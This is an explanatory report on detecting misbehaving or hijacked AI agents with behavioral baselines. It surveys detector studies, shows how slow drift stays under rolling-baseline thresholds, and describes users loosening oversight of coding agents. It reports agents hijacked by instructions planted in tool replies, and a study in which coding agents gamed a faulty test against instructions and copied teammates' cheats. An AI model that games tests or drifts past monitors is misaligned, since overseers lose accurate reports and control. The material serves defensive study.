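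A more restricted arrangement worked better. Canale sent the riskiest alerts straight to people and let a stronger model, Gemini 4, close the others only if it was at least 90% confident that they were harmless. In three simulated companies, this cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day without dismissing any of the 127 detected attacks. In three more, it dismissed four of 128. These losses are small, but because the arrangement only filters existing alerts, it can't recover the roughly 40% of attacks that the detectors missed.

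### Outside the laboratory

In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) tried to explain why anomaly detection had done well in research papers but rarely in working networks. They argued that machine learning is better at recognizing things similar to its examples than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector usually learns only from ordinary activity and treats anything else as suspicious. That works in a closed world, where the examples cover every kind of ordinary activity, but real networks keep producing new kinds of ordinary activity.

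They also described a gap between a statistical result and its meaning. Software can easily find an outlier on a chart of network connections by duration and data volume, but somebody still has to find out whether it represents a thief copying a database or an engineer making a backup.

Later evidence largely supports them. The phone-fraud system learned from examples of fraud and did well. The Los Alamos baselines were built only from ordinary activity, and new pairs of users and machines were so common that a new pair was only weak evidence of misuse.

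Baselines can help when an attacker uses a valid password and does things the account is allowed to do. A list of known attacks is nearly useless in such cases because the individual actions may not match any forbidden pattern, and the difference from the account's past behavior may be the only clue. Insider misconduct is often like this. On the CERT data, the baselines found about half of the cases with a manageable number of false alarms. In Canale's own simulation, only the hourly baselines caught the bulk data thefts within the ten-alarm limit.

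But the red team at Los Alamos also looked like legitimate users, and the baselines there produced an overwhelming number of false alarms. The difference seems to be how often honest people do the same unusual thing. First-time sign-ins are common at a large laboratory, while a service account seldom reads ten times its normal volume for the hour.

The manufacturer could apply this to its invoice agent by setting alarms for a few departures from past behavior that are rare in honest work and typical of theft. Suppose it has 500 suppliers, ten of which change their bank accounts each year, and thieves attempt two false changes. An alarm on every payment into a new account for an existing supplier would go off 12 times a year, and two of those alarms would be for attempted thefts. The precision of about 17% is still low, but the company would need to phone only one supplier a month.

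## What tests on AI agents have found

Tests on AI agents are newer than those on bank cards and computer accounts. Most use simulated workplaces, where the researchers know which runs were attacks.

### Checking order and meaning

*TraceAegis*, the 2025 detector that needs only a log of tool calls, uses traces of normal work to learn what to expect. For each new trace, it first checks the order of the tools and then whether the steps make sense together.

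The software recovers the usual order by assigning each tool a level. Suppose the manufacturer's agent always opens an invoice, looks up the supplier, checks the purchase order and the delivery note in either order, and then pays. The software puts opening the invoice on level 1, the lookup on level 2, both checks on level 3 because their order varies, and the payment on level 4. It then splits each trace into paths with one tool from each level. Here, one path includes the purchase order check and the other includes the delivery note check.

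Next, a language model writes down the conditions that held when the agent followed each path. In the paper's example, a clinic's agent sends one patient with knee pain and another with arm pain to orthopedics. The model combines the two cases into a rule that knee or arm pain leads to orthopedics.

A new trace fails the order check if it contains a path that the agent hasn't followed before, such as paying before checking the purchase order. If the trace passes, a language model compares its conditions with the rules. An agent that sent a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department would fail this second check.

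Both checks have gaps that would matter for payments. If the agent skipped the delivery note, the order check would still pass its trace, because the trace would contain only the familiar path through the purchase order. The second check accepts a step if at least one of its conditions resembles an earlier one. It might pass a payment made in the box supplier's name to an impostor's account because the name matches.

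### How the researchers made the anomalies

*TraceAegis* includes a test with two scenarios, one in which an agent directs clinic patients to departments and one in which an agent handles purchasing for a car manufacturer. Each scenario has 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces contain an unfamiliar sequence of tools. The researchers produced these by asking the agent to do things outside its job, such as searching for sensitive files, or by planting malicious instructions in a tool's reply. The other half follow a familiar sequence but have the wrong content. For example, the clinic's system recommends psychiatry for back pain, or a request for a supplier audit goes to the division that buys equipment.

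The paper summarizes the results with the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both precision and recall are high. With the language model DeepSeek-V3, *TraceAegis* scored 0.965 at the clinic and 0.932 in purchasing. The baseline helped, since the same model scored 0.850 and 0.842 without the learned order and rules.

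The clinic test used 300 normal and 300 abnormal traces, and its figures imply about ten false alarms on the normal ones. If only one trace in 50 were abnormal, the same error rates would give a precision of about 37% and an F1 of 0.54.

The anomalies also suit the detector because each breaks either the usual order or the usual match between conditions and actions, and the detector checks both, whereas the manager's monthly consulting invoice breaks neither. Which kind of anomaly was harder to detect depended on the scenario. In the clinic scenario, with four of the five language models, the detector caught slightly more of the traces with wrong content than of those with unfamiliar sequences. In the purchasing scenario, it found all 150 unfamiliar sequences with every model, but between 64 and 130 of the 150 familiar sequences with wrong content, depending on the model.

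Another test used a real agent that looks for security flaws in a technology company's software. The company's testers staged attacks on the agent. In one, a file in a public code repository caused the agent to write its report before running the checks the report was supposed to describe. *TraceAegis* detected 132 of 140 such disturbances. The paper gives no false-alarm count for this test, so it doesn't show how much work *TraceAegis* would create for the company's staff.

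### Tool names and content

An organization may prefer to log only metadata, such as which tools an agent called and how long the replies were, because the full content can include salaries or medical details. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measured how much this choice weakens attack detection.

Zavrak used 605 ordinary and 3,797 attacked sessions from a public collection. In the attacked sessions, someone had altered the inputs to the agent's tools, the tools' outputs, or both. One set of detectors received only metadata: each tool's name, the length of its output, and a number computed from its inputs. Another set received the text of the inputs and outputs, converted into lists of numbers that represent its meaning.

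The study compares detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen attacked session higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. It is 0.5 for a detector that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect one. Unlike F1, it doesn't depend on the alarm threshold or on how common attacks are.

With metadata alone, the AUROC was about 0.64. With content it was above 0.89 for every neural network Zavrak tried, and 0.975 for a simpler method that combines many decision trees. These attacks mostly changed what the agent read and wrote, without changing which tools it used.

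However, content helped more with some attacks than with others. In one run, a detector found 87% of the attacks that changed both inputs and replies, but only 37% of the 57 that changed inputs alone. Replacing one file path with another changes very little of the text, and so does replacing a supplier's account number with a thief's. This suggests that a company shouldn't rely on general resemblance to catch a swapped account number.

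The content detectors may also have scored well partly by recognizing one language model's style of writing, because that model produced all the attacked sessions, while the ordinary ones came from eight models. Zavrak acknowledges that the data can't rule this out.

### Memorizing the tasks

The collection contains only 80 tasks, each of which appears in many sessions. Splitting the sessions at random will put some sessions from the same task in both the training data and the test data. Zavrak compared a random split with a stricter one that put all of a task's sessions in either the training data or the test data.

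| Information available to the detector | AUROC with shared tasks | AUROC with separate tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Metadata** | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| **Content** | 0.992 | 0.891 |

When training and test sessions shared tasks, the metadata score rose by about 26 points and the content score by 10. Tasks use different tools, so a detector can learn, for instance, that most training sessions with a certain combination of tools were attacks. It will then do well on other sessions of the same task without having learned anything about attacks in general.

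The manufacturer could make this mistake with its own records. If it trained a detector on a few staged attacks, all involving travel claims, the detector might learn to flag travel claims. It would then score well on a test drawn from the same records but miss an attack on the invoice process. A fairer test would use attacks on tasks the detector wasn't trained on.

Zavrak's detectors learned from labeled attacks as well as ordinary sessions, so their scores don't show what a baseline of ordinary behavior could achieve alone. Zavrak also trained one network on ordinary sessions before showing it any labels, but this didn't help. With 5% of the labels, the network had an AUROC of 0.556 with this earlier training and 0.707 without it. With all the labels, the two versions were about equal. This is discouraging for companies like the manufacturer, which have plenty of ordinary records and very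 few labeled attacks.

### New tools and new settings

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviewed eleven evaluations of agent detectors and related tests, including those of TraceAegis and Zavrak. In the test sets that mixed normal and abnormal cases, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the total. None of the evaluations varied that share to test the effect of rarer attacks.

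They then trained several detectors of their own on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 artificial traces from agents that handle email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical work. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. But with the threshold set on the training data and attacks making up 2% of sessions, its precision was only 7.6%, or about twelve false alarms for every real attack it found. The precision varied between 3.9% and 11.7% depending on how many of the harmless sessions resembled attacks.

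When fewer than about half of the tools in the test had appeared in training, the detectors that had done best on familiar tools did worse than the others, because they hadn't been trained to handle unfamiliar ones. Abbasi and colleagues largely fixed this by hiding some of the tool names during training, so that the detectors learned to work without them. A company that often connects its agents to new programs could use the same technique.

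The detectors' performance fell much further when they were tested on a different collection of tasks. The researchers took detectors trained on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo, a set of recorded runs in which agents handle office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Their AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. One type of detector had reached 0.996 when trained and tested within AgentDojo. Within one collection, detectors can tell attacks from ordinary sessions by fixed phrases in the attacks or traces of the template that generated the data, but these cues can fail in another collection.

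These results concern the researchers' own detectors, including one modeled on a published design, and don't show that TraceAegis would fail in the same way. An organization that builds a baseline from its own agent's records doesn't need it to work elsewhere, only to keep working when the agent gets new tools or tasks. High scores on familiar data are poor evidence that it will.

### Learning what an agent may do

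The detectors described so far mostly raise alarms, often after the work is finished. Other researchers use past runs to define a range of allowed behavior and block anything outside it.

*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes software that monitors an agent during a trial period and then generates a policy for each of its tools. Each policy restricts which tools the agent may use beforehand, the hours when it may use the tool, how much text it may process and what form the inputs must take. This approach assumes that nothing improper happens during the trial, though staff can review rare inputs and exclude them.

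One test used software to judge runs of two AI agents, a research assistant and an IT support agent. For each agent, the software learned from 60 ordinary runs, then judged 40 new ordinary runs and ten with malicious or misleading inputs. In total, it wrongly rejected eight of the 80 ordinary runs (10%) and missed two of the 20 runs with malicious or misleading inputs (also 10%). With only 20 such runs, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

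The software also stopped six runs in which the user's request was harmless but the agent made a mistake, such as inventing a file name. Abaev and colleagues reasonably don't count these as wrongful rejections, but users would still have had problems with 14 of 80 ordinary requests. With a weaker language model, such mistakes rose from four to 24 for the research assistant and from two to 13 for the IT agent, so a policy that fits an agent well can still cause many more interruptions after a change of model.

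With ten examples, the software produced rules for inputs that allowed almost any text, and with 60 it produced much narrower ones. Sanders and Yue had found the opposite for cloud accounts, where longer records tended to produce looser policies because each new action added a permission. Here the software also has to guess the general form of an acceptable input, and ten examples were too few for that.

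Even a policy learned from 60 runs needs careful reading. One example in the paper is meant to let the research assistant read text files in only two folders, but the printed pattern ends with an alternative that matches any text file whose path contains no spaces. An administrator who read only the description would think the limit was much tighter than it is.

### Where a value came from

An attacker can choose the wording of a malicious email but can't easily hide that an account number came from an email. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) describes a system based on this idea. The system records whether each input came from the user's request, from a trusted source such as the company's contact list, or from an untrusted one such as an incoming message. A classifier trained on ordinary and attacked runs then allows the action, blocks it or marks it as ambiguous.

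Ambiguous actions go to a second check, which allows values that have appeared in earlier legitimate runs and come from trusted sources. A language model judges the remaining actions by comparing them with the user's request. In the main test, only 3.1% of actions reached this last step.

The agent itself reports where each value came from, which is a weakness because the system is meant to catch agents that have gone wrong. The software checks these reports against the original text where it can, but Sequeira and Iqbal accept that it still depends partly on the agent reporting accurately.

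In tests with seven agents and about 5,400 runs, the system blocked 3.6% of ordinary runs and missed 3.2% of attacks. For the banking agent, the figures were 2.1% and 1.3%. If the system wrongly blocked 2.1% of the manufacturer's payments, it would stop about 210 good payments out of 10,000 a year, which a clerk could manage.

The system did much worse on tasks from two older benchmarks that it hadn't trained on, blocking 35.6% of ordinary runs and missing 9.1% of attacks. For the banking agent, the share of ordinary runs blocked rose to 22.2%, which would mean blocking about 2,220 of the manufacturer's payments. The estimate is rough, because there were only 126 ordinary runs across all seven agents, but the cause is fairly clear. In the training data, users usually gave at least one important detail themselves, such as the account number. In the older tasks they said things like "read the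 file and pay the bill", so every detail came from an untrusted source, as it does for an agent that pays invoices from email.

Sequeira and Iqbal say in their summary that the system blocks 94.3% of attacks on the older tasks and allows 95.1% of ordinary runs. Those figures come from a version that used hand-designed checks and learned from the same runs it was tested on. When they held some runs back for testing, that version blocked 93.2% of attacks and allowed 87.1% of ordinary runs. Progent, which uses policies specified in advance, blocked fewer attacks (88.4%) but allowed more ordinary runs (93.7%). Learning the envelope from past runs saved the work of writing it but didn't clearly produce a better one.

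### Monitors that don't use a baseline

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys 90 studies, nine of which are mainly about detecting abnormal behavior. Only two of the nine rely mainly on learning what is normal from earlier runs. Six use language models to judge a trace against the task, the expected behavior or a set of safety requirements, and one of these six also uses learned deviations. The remaining study checks whether an agent keeps making the same calls with similar content and so seems to be stuck.

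Such a monitor can work on an agent's first day. AlignmentCheck, for example, gives a language model the original request and a list of the agent's actions, and has it judge whether the latest one serves some purpose other than the user's. Abbasi and colleagues found that AlignmentCheck had an AUROC of 0.930 on the AgentDojo runs where the detectors trained on other data did no better than guessing. But if 2% of sessions were attacks, only 9.6% of its alarms would be correct.

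Sequeira and Iqbal also tested their language model without the two earlier checks. The table shows the results alongside those of the learned envelopes.

| System and test | Ordinary runs blocked | Harmful runs missed |
|---|---|---|
| **AgentGuardian, two applications** | 10% | 10% |
| **Agent-Sentry, main test** | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| **Agent-Sentry, tasks from older benchmarks** | 35.6% | 9.1% |
| **Agent-Sentry's language model alone, carefully tuned instructions** | 2.0% | 4.6% |
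| **Agent-Sentry's language model alone, basic instructions** | 18.0% | 24.5% |

The last two rows use the same runs as the main test. With well-tuned instructions, the language model alone did about as well as the whole system, but took 2.4 seconds per run instead of less than a tenth of a second. With basic instructions, it did far worse. A company that uses the language model alone doesn't need history, but has to test its instructions carefully.

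The two approaches can also fail on different cases. If an agent told to pay the day's invoices pays a convincing fake, it is doing what the user asked, so a monitor that checks only the request is unlikely to flag the payment. A baseline shows that the account is new. But Agent-Sentry doesn't necessarily block a payment to an unfamiliar account. If the classifier finds the payment ambiguous, the payment can go to the language model, which Sequeira and Iqbal warn won't reliably catch a fake invoice that looks just like a real one.

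### Products and their missing accuracy figures

Google and Microsoft offer services that watch agents for unusual behavior. The services' designs are public, but their documentation has no figures for recall, precision or false alarms in customers' systems.

Google's service first runs a fast statistical pass, then has a language model review the unusual sessions. According to Google Cloud, a third stage examines individual tool calls and the history of their inputs. The service includes detectors for common threats, including tool misuse, abuse of access rights, endless loops and agents that abandon their assigned role, so the later stages check for more than new behavior. Customers have to record the full text of prompts and replies, which makes sense given how poorly metadata performed in Zavrak's tests.

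The language model can catch only the harmful sessions that the first pass selects. If the first pass selected 60% of them and the model recognized 90% of those, the service would catch 54% overall. Google doesn't publish either rate. A company could estimate the first rate by staging attacks on its own agents and counting how many of those sessions reached the language model.

Microsoft's service relies on simpler signals. Two of them, use of unfamiliar resources and spikes in sign-ins, are based on the agent's past behavior. Microsoft also lists failed attempts to access resources the agent isn't authorized to use, and activity that matches known attacks. These detections run after the event but can still limit later damage, because a customer can set a policy that blocks any agent with a high risk level. But an invoice agent that pays an impostor may sign in as often as usual and use its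 usual payment system, in which case neither check based on its past would flag it.

An administrator who investigates an alarm can clear it in two ways. "Confirm safe" marks the alarm as a mistake and sets the system to avoid flagging similar activity. "Dismiss risk" clears the alarm but lets the system flag similar activity again. "Dismiss risk" is usually safer for an unusual but legitimate year-end payment run, since the same pattern in July might be worth investigating.

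The result closest to a field result in these studies comes from *TraceAegis*, which found 132 of 140 disturbances staged in a working company's agent, but that figure covers only recall. Google may soon make it easier for customers to collect their own figures. Pogorelec quotes a Google developer blog post in which an engineer says the company is working on letting users describe the anomalies they want to detect in ordinary language and test the resulting detectors on past traffic. The manufacturer could use such a test to count how many of last year's good payments a new detector would have flagged. To find out how many thefts the detector would miss, the manufacturer would have to add staged ones, because last year's traffic probably contains very few identified thefts.

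## How gradual drift makes risky actions look normal

A test on last year's payments would compare a detector with one fixed description of normal behavior, but many products keep changing that description in live use. Software updates a rolling baseline with recent behavior, whereas a frozen baseline stays as it was on a chosen date until somebody changes it. Updating prevents many false alarms when a business changes, but the software can also come to treat drift, or gradual change in behavior, as normal, whether the change is harmless or risky.

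### How a rolling baseline follows a steady rise

Suppose one of the manufacturer's agents buys diesel for its trucks every day. Spending averages $2,000 a day, with a standard deviation of $100. The software flags any day when spending is more than three standard deviations, or $300, above the rolling average.

At the end of each day, the software moves the average a fraction a of the way toward the new figure:

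new average = old average + a × (today's spending − old average)

Statisticians call this exponential smoothing. If a is 0.05 and the agent spends $2,100, the average rises by $5, to $2,005.

Now suppose spending rises by d dollars every day, by accident or by someone's design. Each update closes a fraction a of the gap between spending and the average, and the next day's rise adds d to it:

tomorrow's gap = (1 − a) × today's gap + d

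The gap stops growing when the update removes as much as the rise adds, which happens when

gap = d/a

Nau (2014), in *Forecasting with moving averages*, gets the same result from the average age of the data in the estimate. That age is 1/a days, or 20 days here, so the estimate lags a steady trend by about 20 days.

If σ is the standard deviation and k is the number of standard deviations the software tolerates, no alarm sounds as long as d/a stays below kσ, or

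d < a × k × σ = 0.05 × 3 × $100 = $15

An agent whose spending rises by $14.90 a day never sets off the alarm, because the gap between its spending and the baseline levels off at $298, which is below the alarm threshold. After 100 days it is spending $3,490 a day, almost $1,500 more than at the start. A sudden jump of $301 would have set off the alarm on the first day.

Real spending varies from day to day, which makes drift easier to notice than this calculation suggests. With a rise of $5 a day, the gap between daily spending and the recent average settles at $100. If the variation follows a bell curve, spending then crosses the cutoff about one day in 41, compared with one day in 650 without drift. That would produce eight or nine alarms over a year in which daily spending rose by $1,825. But each alarm would be for a day when spending was only slightly more than $300 above the recent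 average, and a clerk who compared it with the previous week might well dismiss it.

The problem gets worse if the software also updates the standard deviation. A steady rise spreads out the recent figures, which increases the standard deviation and therefore raises the cutoff. If spending rises by $14.90 a day, the estimated standard deviation grows from $100 to about $307, and the cutoff goes from $300 to about $920 above the average. Once the software has adapted, no steady rise is steep enough to cross the cutoff, although a steep one may cause an alarm in its first few days.

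The speed at which the baseline updates also affects how much drift it allows. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends weekly rolling windows for agents that developers are still changing, and monthly or longer ones for stable agents. Suppose the software takes a simple average of the days in the window. By Nau's formula, a window of m days lags (m + 1)/2 days behind a trend, which is 4 days for a week and 15.5 for a month. With the same $300 tolerance, the monthly window would allow a rise of about $19 a day and the weekly one nearly $75, so the agents that developers are still changing could drift faster than stable ones without being flagged.

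### Frozen baselines and running totals

A frozen baseline would keep the diesel cutoff at $2,300. If we ignore daily variation, a rise of $14.90 a day would cross it on day 21, and a rise of $5 a day would cross it on day 61.

Waiting for one day to cross a cutoff wastes evidence, because 30 days that are each slightly high can be more suspicious than one day that is very high. Henshaw and Karmakar included 20 borderline cases among their suspicious sign-in scenarios, and the statistical detector caught only three of them. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small departures instead. If z is the z-score of today's spending against the frozen baseline, the running total S is

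S = the larger of 0 and (yesterday's S + z − 0.5)

The software raises an alarm when S passes 5. Subtracting 0.5 each day keeps ordinary variation from building up in S. If spending stays $100 above the old average, z is 1, S grows by 0.5 a day, and the alarm sounds on day 11.

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares the running total with a cutoff of three standard deviations when the figures vary randomly. The running total detects a lasting shift of one standard deviation after an average of 10 observations, compared with 44 for the cutoff. It also raises fewer false alarms, one every 465 observations rather than one every 370. The cutoff is slightly faster for large shifts, so people often use both.

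These comparisons work only if the old average is still the right standard. Suppose the manufacturer buys more trucks, which permanently raises its daily diesel bill by $400. The table shows how each method would respond, ignoring daily variation.

| Method | Rise of $14.90 a day | Rise of $5 a day | Legitimate jump of $400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rolling baseline** | No alarm | No alarm | Alarms for six days, then none |
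| **Frozen baseline** | Alarm on day 21 | Alarm on day 61 | Alarm every day until someone resets it |
| **Frozen baseline with a running total** | Alarm on day 12 | Alarm on day 24 | Alarm every day from the second, until someone resets it |

The last column shows why AWS advises against freezing a baseline when an agent goes live. AWS warns that a frozen baseline will eventually flag every day as anomalous. A clerk who has dismissed forty alarms about the new trucks probably won't investigate the forty-first. The rolling baseline avoids this, but its alarms stop after six days, whether or not anyone has found out why spending rose.

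AWS also says that baselines which evolve automatically catch drift that fixed thresholds miss. They can when the fixed threshold is very high. For example, a limit of $10,000 a day would never detect the rise in diesel spending. But an evolving baseline can also miss drift that a tight, frozen one would catch.

As a compromise, a company could apply the running total to a rolling baseline. The total then keeps growing whenever the gap exceeds half a standard deviation, so the largest rise that escapes detection falls from $15 a day to $2.50 a day. At that rate, the daily amount could still increase by about $900 over a year.

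Public health researchers face a similar problem, since an outbreak can raise the baseline they use to detect it. *Modeling emergency department visit patterns for infectious disease complaints* simulated outbreaks by adding respiratory cases to hospital records. A cumulative test detected more of the outbreaks than testing each day separately. Adjusting the forecast for recent errors didn't help, because the adjusted forecast tended to underestimate outbreaks that lasted several days.

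One partial remedy is a guard band, a gap between the baseline period and the day being tested. Two of the methods in *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks*, a study of Ross River virus in Australia, use a two-day gap. *Syndromic Surveillance Using Veterinary Laboratory Data* describes a 10-day gap after a 50-day baseline. For the diesel agent, adding that 10-day gap to a simple 50-day average would lower the fastest rise that could go unnoticed from about $11.80 a day to $8.50. The veterinary researchers also removed suspected outbreaks from the baseline. This keeps out events that trigger an alarm, but slow drift doesn't trigger one, so it becomes part of the baseline.

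Even a frozen baseline can miss slow change if monitoring ends too soon. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, gradually corrupted the sensor readings of four simulated robots and compared their prediction errors with a baseline recorded before the corruption began. Each detector missed almost all drift below a narrow range of rates and caught nearly all drift above it. Each run ended 700 steps after the drift began, so longer runs might have revealed some of the slow drifts. No detector caught corruption that rose and fell in a regular cycle. A one-legged hopping robot often fell over before any alarm, though it was unstable even without drift. The experiment tested faulty sensors rather than bad decisions, but with any agent, the damage could come before the alarm.

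### The same process in human organizations

People also adjust their idea of normal to what they have recently seen. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named one form of this the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of why NASA launched the shuttle Challenger in January 1986. The shuttle's booster rockets had rubber rings that sealed the joints against hot gas. The gas was not supposed to damage the rings, but engineers found damage after the second flight, in 1981. They analyzed it, concluded that the safety margin was sufficient, and approved further flights. They found more damage after later flights, and treated each safe return as further evidence that the damage was acceptable.

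The shuttle program had flown 24 missions by then, according to Vice's *how mistakes were made*. On a call before the launch, engineers from Thiokol, the booster manufacturer, advised against flying in the cold, and a NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. By the same calculation used for a new agent's clean record, 24 flights without losing a shuttle are compatible with a loss rate of up to about 12% per flight.

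Drawing on NASA's records and interviews, Vaughan argued that the engineers and managers had mostly followed their procedures and believed the risk was acceptable. Later writers often describe something closer to rule-breaking. *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance* (Schneier, 2016) defines the term as a gradual process in which flagrant violations become normal even though everyone involved knows better. The difference matters to anyone who relies on reviewers to catch drift, because people whose standard has moved will honestly report that everything is normal, while those who know they are breaking a rule can admit it when asked.

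Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, offered a more general explanation in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He described work as bounded by three limits: financial failure, unmanageable workload, and unsafe operation. Managers cut costs to stay away from the first, and staff save effort to stay away from the second. Both pressures move work toward the third, which is usually hard to see. Rasmussen drew on investigations of disasters including the Bhopal gas leak and the Zeebrugge ferry sinking. His model explains the direction of drift but doesn't predict its speed.

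Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) examined how two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. Snook used the term "practical drift" for the way everyday practice slowly moves away from written procedure. Each unit had developed routines that worked locally and would have looked normal compared with its own history. The helicopter crews, for example, stayed on a different radio frequency from the fighters, which caused no trouble until the fighters had to identify them.

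These accounts explain persuasively how drift happened in particular cases, but all of them start from disasters. The U.S. Army's *When Cutting Corners Becomes the Norm* does the same, citing an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery that killed 15 workers. People rarely write books about organizations that relaxed a rule without harm, even though some rules are unnecessary, so these cases can't show how often relaxed standards lead to accidents.

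The manufacturer could drift like this before it installs an agent. Suppose a busy clerk pays a reliable supplier before the delivery note arrives, and the goods turn up the next day. Other clerks start doing the same, and within two years 30% of payments go out without a note. If the company builds its baseline from those payments, the software will treat a missing note as ordinary, even if the written rule still requires one.

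### Users who approve more over time

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to companies that let AI systems act on text from untrusted sources. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes his argument that these companies "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Rehberger says they skip human oversight because the system worked last time. He argues by analogy, so his claim needs evidence that people relax their oversight of agents without good reason.

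There is good evidence that users relax their oversight of AI agents as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analyzed how people use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users had switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. When Anthropic's own staff used the agent, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. On this reading, users gave the agent more freedom because it did good work, as they might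 with a new employee.

The figures have other possible explanations. The software requires manual approval by default, so some users may have taken time to change a setting they never liked. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more interruptions. Anthropic also points out that software is unusually easy to test and review before release. A programmer can interrupt an agent and undo its last change, but a clerk who interrupts the invoice agent after it has paid a thief may not get the money back.

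A high approval rate doesn't show that people are reviewing requests carefully, because careful reviewers of a good agent and people who click without reading would both approve most requests. A more useful measure is how often people stop a bad action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a coding study with 1,053 paid testers in which researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

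These results are strong evidence that attention fades within a session, although the testers had less at stake because they weren't working on their own projects. The results don't show that attention also fades over months. Anthropic also used them to justify replacing manual approval with its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. In ordinary use, people approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they still exercise judgment when a question seems worth considering.

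Users' settings show a more lasting change. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without asking permission, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Most of these rules were very broad. About 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that were practically equivalent. Such a rule stays in force after the user has forgotten the task that prompted it. Some of this trust may be justified by the commands users saw, but the rules also cover many commands they never saw.

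### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can pick up a lower standard from one another without any person relaxing the rules. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in which agents wrote code for problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions told agents not to get around the test and to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

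Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' earlier submissions, which the system had automatically labeled accepted or rejected based on whether they passed the tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid also changed the labels while keeping the cheat the same. Cheating fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. The label therefore seems to act partly as permission, but the record also gives agents a method that is still useful after a rejection. The timing of warnings from honest teammates made a large difference. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record left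 the cheat unlabeled, compared with 82% if the record had already marked it as accepted.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, with no warnings, the share of agents that cheated grew from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Vaid didn't test monitoring software, but the results imply that software comparing each agent with the rest of its network would have rated cheating as less unusual every round. In the teams where nearly everyone copied an accepted cheat, it would have rated the honest agent as the unusual one.

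The cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%. The networks' agents all followed the rule on their second problem. Every task involved programming and a test that honest work couldn't pass, and most of the experiments used a single model. The rates may be very different for an agent that pays invoices.

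An invoice agent could still face the same conditions. If the payment system rejects any invoice without a delivery note number, and one agent gets an invoice through by making up a number, other agents will see an accepted payment in the shared record. Vaid suggests labeling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. The manufacturer could similarly check the delivery note number against the warehouse's records before marking the payment as complete.

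### Limits that don't move with the average

Schneier passes on general advice, such as paying attention to weak signals and making it safe for staff to speak up. A company that uses baselines can be more specific because it can measure how far behavior has drifted.

Measuring gradual drift first requires a fixed reference point. The manufacturer could keep its rolling baseline for daily alarms and also save a dated copy, noting which model the agent was using, who approved the baseline and why. Comparing the agent's current behavior with that copy would show the total change since someone last deliberately approved a baseline.

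The company can then require a new approval when that total passes a set amount. Suppose it chooses $500 for the diesel agent and compares the average of the past seven days with the dated baseline. If daily spending rose by $14.90 each day, this would trigger a review on day 37. If it rose by $5 each day, the review would come on day 104. If the software used its slower rolling average instead, the review in the $14.90 case would not come until day 53, when daily spending had risen by about $790. Buying new trucks would also trigger a review, but the company would only need to approve the increase once and could then set a new dated baseline. AWS recommends matching anomalies with changes to an agent's model or configuration, which would help the reviewer find such explanations.

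Drift can also happen through approved increases. Four routine approvals of $500 each would double the diesel bill, though each would look modest compared with the previous bill. The reviewer should see the change since the original baseline as well as the change since the latest one. The original baseline may also be flawed. It would include the manager's consulting payments if the company chose a date after that scheme began.

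For actions that could do serious damage, the company can set limits that apply regardless of past behavior. Anthropic's automated check has "hard denies", categories designed never to be approved, such as sending a company's code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally. The check also suspends users' broadest standing permissions while it runs, so a rule somebody wrote months ago for convenience doesn't let a dangerous command skip review. The manufacturer might decide that no agent may spend more than $5,000 a day on diesel or change a supplier's bank account without a person's approval, and let only the directors alter those limits.

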